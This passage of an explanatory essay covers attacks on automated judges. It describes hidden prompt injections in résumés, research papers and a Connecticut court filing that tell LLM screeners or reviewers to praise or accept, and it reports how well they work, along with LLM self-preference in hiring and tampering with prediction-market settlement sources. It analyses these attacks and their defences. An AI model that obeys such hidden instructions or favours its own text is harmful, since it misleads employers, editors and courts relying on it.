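Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally overtake stronger ones, but their results imply a larger effect for DeepSeek-V3.2, with which one sentence outweighed five years of experience. Five weaker candidates in a pool of ten have an average rank of eighth at the lowest, so a gain of 6.5 places must have lifted them to an average of 1.5 or better.

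The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the trick, because they cannot all come first. In pools of equal candidates, it approached zero once about 80% had added the text. If only one real résumé in 1,400 contains an instruction, an applicant who hides one will rarely compete with another who has done the same, which is when the trick works best.

The experiment probably overstates the effect in practice. It covered only one job and two models, the résumés differed only in experience and the added text, and the model received each résumé whole instead of split into fields.

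### Letting a chatbot write the résumé

An applicant can also benefit from a model's preferences without hiding anything. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They had several language models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's, without being told which was which.

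After statistical controls for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models chose their own summaries more often than the human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. A model with a 67-point gap chose its own summary about five times in six, and one with an 82-point gap did so about 91 times in 100. Statistical controls cannot capture everything that makes writing good, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare some of the summaries. Three models still tended to pick their own version when the human judges had preferred the human-written one.

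Using any capable model to write the summary seems to matter more than using the employer's model, although the study describes this as self-preference. The gaps were much smaller when models compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5% after the same controls, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five people, one with the person's own summary and one with a summary by the judging model. The model picked four of the ten résumés for interview. Résumés with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. A person's two résumés differed only in the wording of the summary. Real applicants also differ in experience, so the wording would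 probably matter less.

An applicant who does this normally breaks no rule. Whether it is gaming or honest improvement depends on whether the summary only sounds better or describes the person more clearly. The employer can reduce the advantage by changing the judge's instructions or adding other judges. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the text cut the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Letting two small models with weak preferences outvote the large one cut the gaps to 30 and 23 points, respectively. The small models could also outvote the large model's sound judgements, so an employer should check that the panel still picks good candidates.

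### Research papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it, and the author wants them to recommend acceptance. The reviewers are usually volunteers with little time, and some give the paper to a chatbot.

A researcher's financial interest in publication is mostly indirect. TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* notes that a peer-reviewed publication can help an academic's career, and through it their salary. The interest would be direct at a university that pays a bonus for each paper, but none of the studies below connects a hidden instruction to such a bonus. Research papers are therefore a weaker example of manipulation for money than job applications, but they are easier to study because many are public.

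In July 2025, the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. According to TechRepublic, the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin ran his own searches that month and found 18, as he reports in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). Ten of the hidden texts instructed the AI model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined in detail which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

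Many of the texts were identical or nearly so, and Lin infers that authors copied them from one another. He found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites. His count is a minimum, because he searched for known phrases and would have missed different wording. Authors could also hide an instruction in the version that goes to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

### How AI reviewers respond

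Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*Give a Positive Review Only*, 2025) copied four hidden texts from real papers into 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and asked five models to rate the papers from 1 to 10. They also had a model rewrite the hidden text up to three times, using the simulated reviewer's responses to improve it. The table gives average ratings for three of the four copied texts and one of the two rewritten versions.

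| Model | No hidden text | Demand for praise | Demand for praise and acceptance | Detailed outline | Tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 | 8.45 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 | 7.71 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.61 | 9.05 | 9.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.84 | 7.19 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 5.93 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

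The simple demand for praise, the most common kind in Lin's collection, had almost no effect on GPT-5 and none on Gemini. Authors who copied it may have risked exposure for no benefit. GPT-5 was the hardest to influence. The detailed outline raised its average score by 1.24 points. Zhou and colleagues also report this gain as 1.60, which does not match their averages.

The human reviewers had given these papers an average score of 5.12, so all five models scored them higher than people did even without hidden text. These high scores limit what an author can gain by adding it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple instructions could push acceptance rates to 100% for ICLR 2024 papers, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test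 in which hidden text from a real preprint made no clear difference because the model's review was already very positive.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) also reports a test on ICLR 2024 papers containing a hidden request for a rating of 9 or 10. The AI reviewer's average rating rose by 1.24 points (17.71%) for 50 random submissions and by 1.64 points (23.56%) for 50 rejected ones, which implies that both groups started at about 7.0. The random group included accepted papers, so the reviewer seems to have been poor at telling good submissions from bad ones, with or without manipulation.

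Hidden text can also make a model overlook errors. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, prepared four versions of a urology paper, one sound and three with planted flaws, and had three models review each version many times. A hidden recommendation to accept raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 2.50 to 5.00 out of 5, GPT-4o mini's from 3.14 to 4.85, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 4.00 to 4.99. Acceptance recommendations rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The models found all the flaws in the methods section in 56.3% of reviews without the hidden text and 25.6% with it.

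Asking for a strict review helped little in this experiment. Two models still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended only minor revisions, whatever was wrong with the paper. Lin, by contrast, reports that hidden text had no effect in his informal test when he explicitly asked for criticism. Choi and colleagues used small models that are now old, and all four manuscript versions came from a single paper.

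Newer models have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that hidden text substantially raised several models' ratings of papers that had scored poorly without it. In tests on Gemini-3-Flash, the wording of the hidden text mattered most, but its position in the paper also made a clear difference. Zhou and colleagues had found that their attack worked at the beginning, middle or end, so position may matter more for some models than for others.

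An author's chance of success is lower than any of these figures, because the reviewer must first give the file to a model. The published version of *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. If each of those reviewers uploaded the whole paper, a hidden instruction in a paper with four reviewers would reach at least one reviewer's model about half the time. The true figure is probably lower, since some reviewers only use a model to polish their own sentences. The attack that Zhou and colleagues tested works when a program extracts the text from a PDF, but a program that processes images of the pages never receives the white text.

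### When moderate detection beats strict detection

The economist Joshua Gans concludes that, in one special case, organisers should not catch as many hidden instructions as they can. In *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, he models peer review as a market in which referees can either read papers themselves or leave them to an AI.

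If AI reviews take almost no effort, referees may delegate all their work out of laziness. If the AI is also a poor judge, acceptance is a weak sign of a paper's quality, and the market collapses.

Now suppose that authors can hide instructions and that organisers catch a certain share of them. A weak paper gains more from an instruction than a good one, which might well be accepted without it. For illustration, suppose an instruction raises the chance of acceptance to 80%, from 70% for a good paper and 20% for a weak one, and exposure harms an author as much as acceptance benefits them. By the incentive condition, an author with a good paper hides an instruction only if the chance of exposure is below 10%, while an author with a weak paper does so if it is below 60%.

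In Gans's model, if organisers catch 5% of offenders, every author cheats, so finding a hidden instruction reveals nothing about the paper's quality. If they catch 90%, no one cheats, but referees go back to delegating every review to a poor automated judge. At 30%, only authors with weak papers cheat, so a hidden instruction is evidence of a weak paper. A referee who always delegates then risks endorsing such papers, and so has a reason to read some submissions personally. If referees read every submission, hidden instructions would be useless, authors would stop writing them, and delegating would be safe again. Referees therefore read some submissions and delegate the rest, which can keep the market functioning.

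The benefit disappears when the AI is at least a reasonable judge. Strict detection is then best, because referees can safely leave all the reviewing to the AI.

The result is hard to apply. Organisers would have to keep the detection rate within unknown limits and deliberately let some cheats through, even though scanning a file for white text takes almost no effort. If AI reviewers are as poor as the ICLR 2024 test suggests, organisers can get the same benefit more directly by making sure that people read the papers.

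### A court filing in Connecticut

A litigant who persuades a judge may win damages or a court order. If the court or the other side's lawyers use a language model to summarise a filing, an instruction hidden in the filing can affect the summary they read.

Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports a case in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other claims. In late July 2026 he filed documents containing several notes in white 3-point type, with instructions for any AI model that read the filing to produce output that agreed with him.

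Somebody at the court noticed that two of the man's filings had more white space than his others, looked closer and found the hidden text. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., said that the court does not process documents with AI. The instruction therefore could not have influenced the court, but it could have affected an AI summary made for the defendant's lawyers.

Spader issued a 14-page sanction decision, in which he treated the attempt as serious whether or not it could have worked. His reasoning, which is not specific to AI, was that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opposing party, and that anything a party says to influence a decision must be open so the other side can answer it. He compared the hidden text to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror during a trial. He did not object to litigants using AI openly, and wrote that it could help people who cannot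 afford a lawyer to put a readable case before the court.

The same principle would matter more in an arbitration where a model summarises the parties' documents or drafts the award, because the model might follow instructions hidden in those documents.

Elliott told Koebler that the text was an audit of the court's systems. He argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would respond to it and prove that the court used one. The court used no AI, but a person found the text.

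### Was the hidden text a trap?

Some researchers have defended their hidden instructions in a similar way. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, reports that one author called the text a defence against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI. The Decoder (2025) reports that this defence came from Waseda University in Japan, while a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said an affected paper would be withdrawn.

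The defence has some merit, because a hidden instruction doesn't affect a reviewer who reads the paper personally, and many publishers forbid reviewers to use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript against the rules has also done something wrong.

But a demand for praise works poorly as a trap because it produces hardly any evidence that a reviewer used a model. After a favourable review, the author cannot tell whether a person liked the paper, a model obeyed the instruction, or a model produced the kind of generous review it usually does. Keuper's result makes the last possibility hard to exclude. The author also has an incentive to keep quiet about such a review. Lin argues that an honest trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as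 one to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 texts in his collection favoured the author.

Lin says some authors may have copied the text without much thought, so he does not conclude that all of them meant to deceive. He classifies hiding such text as a questionable research practice, a less serious category than fabrication or plagiarism, but says institutions may judge it more severely if an author demonstrably deceived an editor and changed the result.

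Conference organisers have set traps that do meet Lin's test. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes two cases from that year. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots. Its organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out for any language model to use certain phrases in its review. The organisers of ICML, another machine learning conference, had done something similar with every submission. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who led the ICML effort, says it identified hundreds of reviewers using AI against the rules, and the conference rejected their reviews. ICML also rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for violations of its policy on AI in reviewing.

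These traps rely on phrases that an honest reviewer is unlikely to write by chance. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress reports a test with three kinds of marker: a particular opening, a technical term and a citation. The researchers checked 38,050 human-written reviews from ICLR 2021 and 2024, and the method falsely flagged none of them. The choice of marker matters because a common phrase would be weaker evidence than a rare one, and a false match could damage someone's reputation.

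The traps catch only careless reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found the NeurIPS text because he sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some of the hidden text visible. Anyone who sees it can delete it before using a chatbot, or remove the phrases from the review afterwards. Auer also objects that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust peer review depends on, but Shah reports overwhelming support from researchers who are tired of reviews copied from chatbots.

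Once organisers add hidden text of their own, finding some in a reviewer's copy no longer proves that the author cheated. Auer initially rejected the first paper in which he found the text because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the trap online. The NeurIPS committee now tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper. The organisers can determine who added it only by comparing the reviewer's copy with the file the author originally submitted.

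## Bets settled by a weather sensor, a music chart and an online map

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events, and the platform names in advance the source that will decide each contract, such as a weather station or a price feed. Job applicants and litigants hide instructions in documents they submit, but bettors submit nothing, so they attack the data source instead.

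A yes-or-no contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If Yes costs 3 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 3%, and whoever takes the other side puts up the remaining 97 cents. The automated judge is software that applies the contract's fixed formula to one input, the source's published figure, and then pays the winners.

Two of the main prediction markets are Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange. Their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

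### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026 it reportedly settled them using one sensor that Météo-France, the national weather service, owns near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April and crossed 22°C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $14,000 on that result, while Euronews puts a user's profit at almost €30,000.

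The second jump, on 15 April, was sharper. The temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C by evening. It then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while the humidity dropped sharply, according to station data in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Half an hour after the spike, the reading had returned to its level before the jump. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that both spikes set the high for the day.

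A Polymarket user called xX25Xx bet $119 that the high on 15 April would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet paid out $21,517 in total, at $1 per contract, so the user had paid about half a cent for each, which implies a roughly 1 in 180 chance of winning.

A price that low makes sense on a cooling evening. The day's high can only rise, so by nightfall most traders treat it as final and sell bets against it for almost nothing. Because later correct readings can't lower the high, a few minutes of false heat are enough to falsify it.

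The evidence that somebody interfered with the station is fairly strong. Météo-France's technicians inspected it, and the agency told the crypto news site DL News that its complaint drew on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. The humidity readings are also consistent with interference, because warming air lowers its relative humidity, whereas a thermometer fault alone would probably have left the readings unchanged.

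The case against any particular bettor is much weaker. The winning bet was 20 times the user's typical wager, and the user deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. But the typical wager was therefore only about $6, and people who place small bets on long shots occasionally win. A trader with a live feed of the sensor could also have bought just after the jump, before prices caught up, without knowing what had caused it. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had such a feed and got an automatic alert on his phone on 6 April. The theory that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter comes from online forums, and investigators have not confirmed it.

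Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's Office for Combating Cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. No arrest or charge has been publicly reported. On 16 July the regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, mainly because it promotes gambling that France has not authorised. Polymarket has gone to court to contest the block, according to KultureGeek's *Polymarket saisit la justice pour contester son blocage en France*. The company says it is in dialogue with the prosecutors.

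The regulator also objects that Polymarket had no system for identifying its users. Anonymity lowers *q*, the chance of being caught, in the incentive condition *pG* − *c* > *qL*. If the bettor did heat the sensor, the cost *c* was little more than the stake and travel to the airport.

Polymarket let both suspicious results stand and did not refund bettors, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a weather station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so the bets still depend on a single device.

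Other people also rely on these readings. Airports use temperature to work out take-off distances and to decide whether a plane needs frost treatment. Hallali's business certifies insurance policies for clients at Charles de Gaulle. These policies pay out when specified conditions occur, without proof of loss, so a policyholder could also have a reason to tamper with a weather station.

### A number one song

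Changing a music chart doesn't require access to any device. "Earrings", a song by Malcolm Todd, rose 70% overnight on Sunday 28 June 2026 and reached the top of Spotify's US streaming chart. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) reports that Spotify had learned of suspicious bets on Kalshi related to the song by Wednesday, and that it removed streams it did not believe came from genuine listeners. Spotify's finding does not establish who arranged the streams or whether that person held any contracts.

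A winning bet on a long shot could pay for a lot of fake listening. At 3 cents a contract, $10,000 buys about 333,000 contracts, which return about $333,000 if the song wins. But this requires other people to bet about $323,000 against the song at that price. As the cheapest offers run out, each further purchase raises the price, and a rush of orders for an unlikely song attracts attention. The manipulator's gain, *G*, therefore depends on how much money others have put into the market.

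Spotify corrected its count within days. A correction protects the losing bettors only if the contract's terms let the corrected figure replace the first one, and the betting platform either has not yet paid the winners or can take the money back.

### A change to the war map

Some Polymarket bets on the war in Ukraine depended on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. The map was changed in November 2025, and dev.ua reports that the institute then had to admit to interference that could have affected who won money. If whoever made the change had a stake in the bets, or acted for someone who did, this was input tampering. An honest mistake would have led to the same payouts, because a bet settled from the map depends only on what the map shows.

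An outsider who wanted to edit such a map would have to break in, or persuade or bribe someone on the staff. The institute draws its map for people who follow the war, and a platform that settles bets with someone else's data has little say in how carefully the owner protects it.

Bettors can also pressure the people who write a source. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. This resembles capture, except that the journalist supplied information and did not run the judge.

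### Bitcoin bets that last five minutes

These isolated incidents don't show how common manipulation is. Dai and colleagues looked for it in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which settles 288 times a day. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. Until August 2026, its outcome depended on two snapshots of a feed from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

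Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above the contract's threshold. Heating a sensor produces a misleading reading, whereas these purchases change the actual market price, which the feed then reports correctly.

The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange by volume, before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. Binance's price was typically about 0.025% away from Chainlink's. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds of each window grew by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the roughly 6% of windows where the contract was trading close to 50 cents just before the end, because pushing the price is most likely to decide the result in those windows.

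Within ten seconds, prices then reversed about a quarter of the movement in the close windows and a tenth in the rest. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of manipulation, since a price change caused by real news would last. But most of the movement did last those ten seconds, so ordinary trading probably contributed to it.

They next classified a tenth of the windows, about 1,600, as manipulated. These had the largest final bursts of trading relative to their usual flow, and were more often at night or on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price. When the burst went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

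The researchers also used blockchain records to identify 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 wallets, the accounts that hold users' funds. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, the professionals who stand ready to buy or sell, lost $0.6 million.

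Some of these numbers would look striking even without manipulation. Any ranking has a top tenth, and a large late trade tends to make the trader's side win, whatever the motive. Selection also inflates the wallets' profits, because the researchers identified manipulators by their gains in those same windows. They acknowledge they did not observe intent.

They also considered hedging as an innocent explanation. A firm that has sold the contract may buy Bitcoin to cover its risk, but it would normally do so gradually over the five minutes rather than in one burst at the end. It would also have almost nothing to cover once one side was nearly certain to win.

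### Why ordinary buyers lose

Dai and colleagues built a model of the two markets to work out who pays for the manipulation. Bitcoin's true value is either *σ* above the line that decides the bet or *σ* below it. *V̄* is the market's estimate of that value relative to the line, given the trades so far. The Yes contract is worth nothing when *V̄* is below −*ε* and $1 when it is above *ε*. In between, its expected payoff in dollars is

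½ + *V̄*/(2*ε*)

The term *ε* stands for the small random gap between the exchange's price and the one that settles the contract.

Suppose a trader sells Bitcoin early in the window. Because the seller may know something, *V̄* falls below −*ε* and Yes becomes worthless. If somebody buys just before the end, and other traders consider the purchase equally informative, the two trades cancel out, so *V̄* returns to zero and Yes is worth 50 cents. A manipulator who holds Yes can do this with one purchase that reflects no information.

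Market makers in the model know that manipulators exist. Once anyone has bought Yes, the market makers treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible push and raise their estimate by less than they otherwise would, so *V̄* stays below zero and Yes is worth less than 50 cents. This hurts everyone who bought Yes, including people who never trade Bitcoin. Only the manipulator can make up the difference with a push. Frequent pushing also makes market makers more suspicious, so manipulators do best by not pushing in some windows.

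### Longer windows and averages

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but the late imbalance on Binance grew by only about 7% when the contract settled. The researchers detected no effect on the price and no reversal. They attribute this to the longer window, which gives ordinary trading more time to move the price away from the line, so a late push rarely decides the result.

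A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the reason. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. Tripling the window multiplies that distance by about 1.7 and makes a very close finish about 42% less likely. The late imbalance fell much more, from 50% to 7%. Perhaps manipulators stop trying when too few windows are close enough to be worth manipulating.

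In August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, Polymarket tried a different remedy and began settling the five-minute contract on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

The late burst of trading largely disappeared after the switch, and large late trades against the favourite no longer won more often than in normal windows. In the 79 days before the switch, the researchers' rule picked out 921 wallets, which had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Over the same length of time afterwards, those wallets made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because accounts chosen for past winnings tend to do worse later. The change in trading is better evidence because it does not depend on which wallets the researchers chose.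 The researchers found no sign that manipulators had learned to spread their trades across the full minute.

The choice of settlement rule matters beyond Bitcoin. Kalshi listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026. US law requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". CME Group, a large futures exchange operator, already settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 seconds or minute.

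Using the day's mean temperature would also have helped protect the Paris bets. A sensor reading 5°C too high for a full hour would have raised the mean by only 0.2°C. But people who bet on the day's high do not want to bet on the mean, so the platform could compromise by using the highest one-hour average. A manipulator would then have to keep the sensor hot for most of an hour, and someone at the airport would be more likely to notice.

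### Several sources and delayed payment

A contract could also settle on the median reading from three weather stations. One false reading cannot push the median outside the range of the other two, but a 5°C error in one reading would move the average by 1.7°C.

Using more sources helps only if manipulating one doesn't move the others. Chainlink's feed already took medians across many exchanges, but that did not stop the Bitcoin manipulation. Traders profit from price gaps between exchanges and quickly close them, so a price change forced on the largest exchange soon spreads to the rest. Tampering with one weather station does not change the readings at others. Music charts from separate streaming services are probably more like weather stations, because a manipulator would need fake listeners on each service.

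Replacing the formula with a language-model judge would not solve the problem, because a model given the same false 22°C reading would have no more information than the formula. If the model also had readings from nearby stations, it might detect the discrepancy, but so could a formula that compared them. Letting the model search the web for other evidence would give bettors new places to plant false reports or hidden instructions.

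Delaying payment gives people time to notice a false reading. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first Paris jump the same evening, and Spotify removed the false streams three days after the song's overnight rise. The platforms could have taken this into account before paying if they had waited a day for the weather bet and a few days for the music bet. The contract must also say whose correction counts and until when, or the platform will still pay on the false figure after the delay.

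Waiting to settle a bet ties up the winners' money, and people who choose a five-minute bet presumably want a quick result. It also gives the losing side time to press the source for a different answer, as bettors allegedly did with the Israeli journalist. If the two sides disagree about whether a figure was false, someone has to decide, and on Polymarket the decision can go to a vote.

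## Disputed bets on Polymarket and the proposal to let an AI decide them

Some Polymarket bets are on questions that no measurement can settle, such as whether a truce with Lebanon's government also binds Hezbollah, or whether a dark jacket and trousers are a suit. For these questions, Polymarket uses an outside service called UMA. Its software accepts a proposed answer if nobody challenges it in time. If users keep challenging, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome, and some of these voters have bet on it.

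Most contracts never reach a vote. Someone submits an answer, and the software pays automatically when a timer runs out. Token holders can overrule this process, so a token holder who has bet on a contract is well placed to manipulate its outcome.

### Proposal, challenge and vote

Every contract has written rules that specify a source of information, an end date and how unusual cases are handled. After the event, a proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. Other users then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the contract pays out and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.

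Anyone who objects must post a bond of the same size. The first objection leads to a new proposal, and an objection to that one leads to a vote. Users argue their case on the chat platform Discord for a day or two, and the vote takes about two more days.

Votes count in proportion to the tokens a voter holds. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes a vote in two stages. Holders first submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy a vote already submitted. UMA then penalizes everyone who voted with the minority.

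UMA says the penalty pushes voters towards the correct outcome, but this works only while voters expect the majority to be correct. Suppose a voter with no bet on the market holds tokens worth $100,000 and would lose 1% of them for being in the minority (both numbers are invented). If she believes the answer is Yes but expects the largest holders to vote No, an honest vote would cost her $1,000 without changing the result. Sealing the votes doesn't help her, because large holders can announce their views on Discord beforehand.

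The penalty also does not deter a manipulator who expects to win the vote, because it falls on the minority, which would then be the honest voters.

### A minerals deal and a suit

One Polymarket contract let people bet on whether Ukraine would sign a rare-earth minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, an essay from a company developing its own settlement system, reports that a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a Yes result despite no evidence of a deal. Bets worth $7 million settled on that result.

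With a quarter of the tokens, the holder could have won alone only if roughly half of all tokens or fewer took part in the vote. If more took part, other voters must have voted the same way, and the penalty gave them a reason to.

Unlike the minerals question, which had a factual answer, another contract depended on what counts as a suit. It asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in one between 22 May and 30 June 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that the contract drew more than $200 million in trading. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said that it lacked a tie or that the pieces did not match. Users proposed and disputed both answers, and the token holders chose No. According to Gensyn, they argued that a similar outfit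 had once been ruled not to be a suit. Losing traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

The verdict alone cannot settle that argument, because honest people could have voted either way. Vague wording therefore makes it hard to tell whether a voter with a bet voted dishonestly. Very large contracts have this problem too. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and traders disagreed about whether it met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders controlled half of the voting power that would decide the dispute.

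### Voters with bets on the outcome

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of a year of UMA votes and Polymarket trading data. Its reporters directly linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. The ten largest wallets usually cast more than half of the votes.

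The 60% figure is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because a person can have a Polymarket account without betting on the disputed contract. The count of 300 disputes is stronger evidence, but it includes disputes in which the voter with a bet held few tokens or would have voted the same way without the bet. It also misses voters who bet from accounts that the reporters could not link to them. Showing that bettors changed results would require finding disputes in which their votes were decisive and the verdict was wrong, as Gensyn says happened with the minerals deal.

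James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He said the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. His explanation may fit some of the cases the newspaper describes. Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. After Israel agreed to a truce with Lebanon's government, voters cast 87% of the tokens for the view that it covered Hezbollah, and he lost. The question was open to interpretation and the vote was lopsided, so the result does not prove manipulation.

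Polymarket's spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a UMA vote, and that the system spreads authority instead of giving it to a single decision maker. That percentage gives small and large contracts equal weight. Gensyn estimates that UMA votes settled roughly $1 billion of Polymarket contracts in April 2026. Polymarket and Kalshi together traded about $24 billion that month, so even if part of the $1 billion had traded earlier, disputed contracts are probably much larger than average. Authority is also not spread very widely if ten wallets can usually decide the vote.

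A voter known as Scout offered the Journal a different defence. He sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks, a start-up that pools other people's tokens and cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. It dismissed him in April over allegations of market manipulation. He denied the allegations but admitted that he routinely bet on contracts he was voting on. He described the choice as one between conflicted traders and "morons with no conflict of interest". He argued that voters with no bet spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while bettors have a reason to do the research.

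He has identified a real problem, since careful work on a dispute takes time and voters without a bet have little reason to spend it. But once Scout has bought Yes, he profits from finding arguments for Yes, whatever the evidence suggests. A platform could instead pay disinterested people to read the evidence. Under the present system, it could not easily bar voters who have a conflict of interest, because most voters are anonymous.

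### What Polymarket controls

Polymarket's own staff resolved disputes in its early years. The company began handing them to UMA in early 2022, when it settled allegations by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission that it had broken the rules. According to The Wall Street Journal, relying on UMA's token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform beyond US regulation. Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms of use, but it still influences how they end.

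In August 2025, UMA approved a version of its software that accepts proposed answers only from a list of approved addresses. The first list had 37 addresses, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). They belonged to employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. The change was meant to reduce hasty proposals, which could delay a contract by up to four days. Critics saw it as a step towards central control.

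This form of access control limits only who can propose an answer. Anyone may still dispute an answer, and the same token holders vote on it, so the new rule would not have stopped the holder in the minerals case. According to Polymarket's documentation in November 2026, anyone could still propose an answer. But the company's changelog lists "managed" proposals alongside ordinary ones, which suggests that the approved list applies to at least some contracts.

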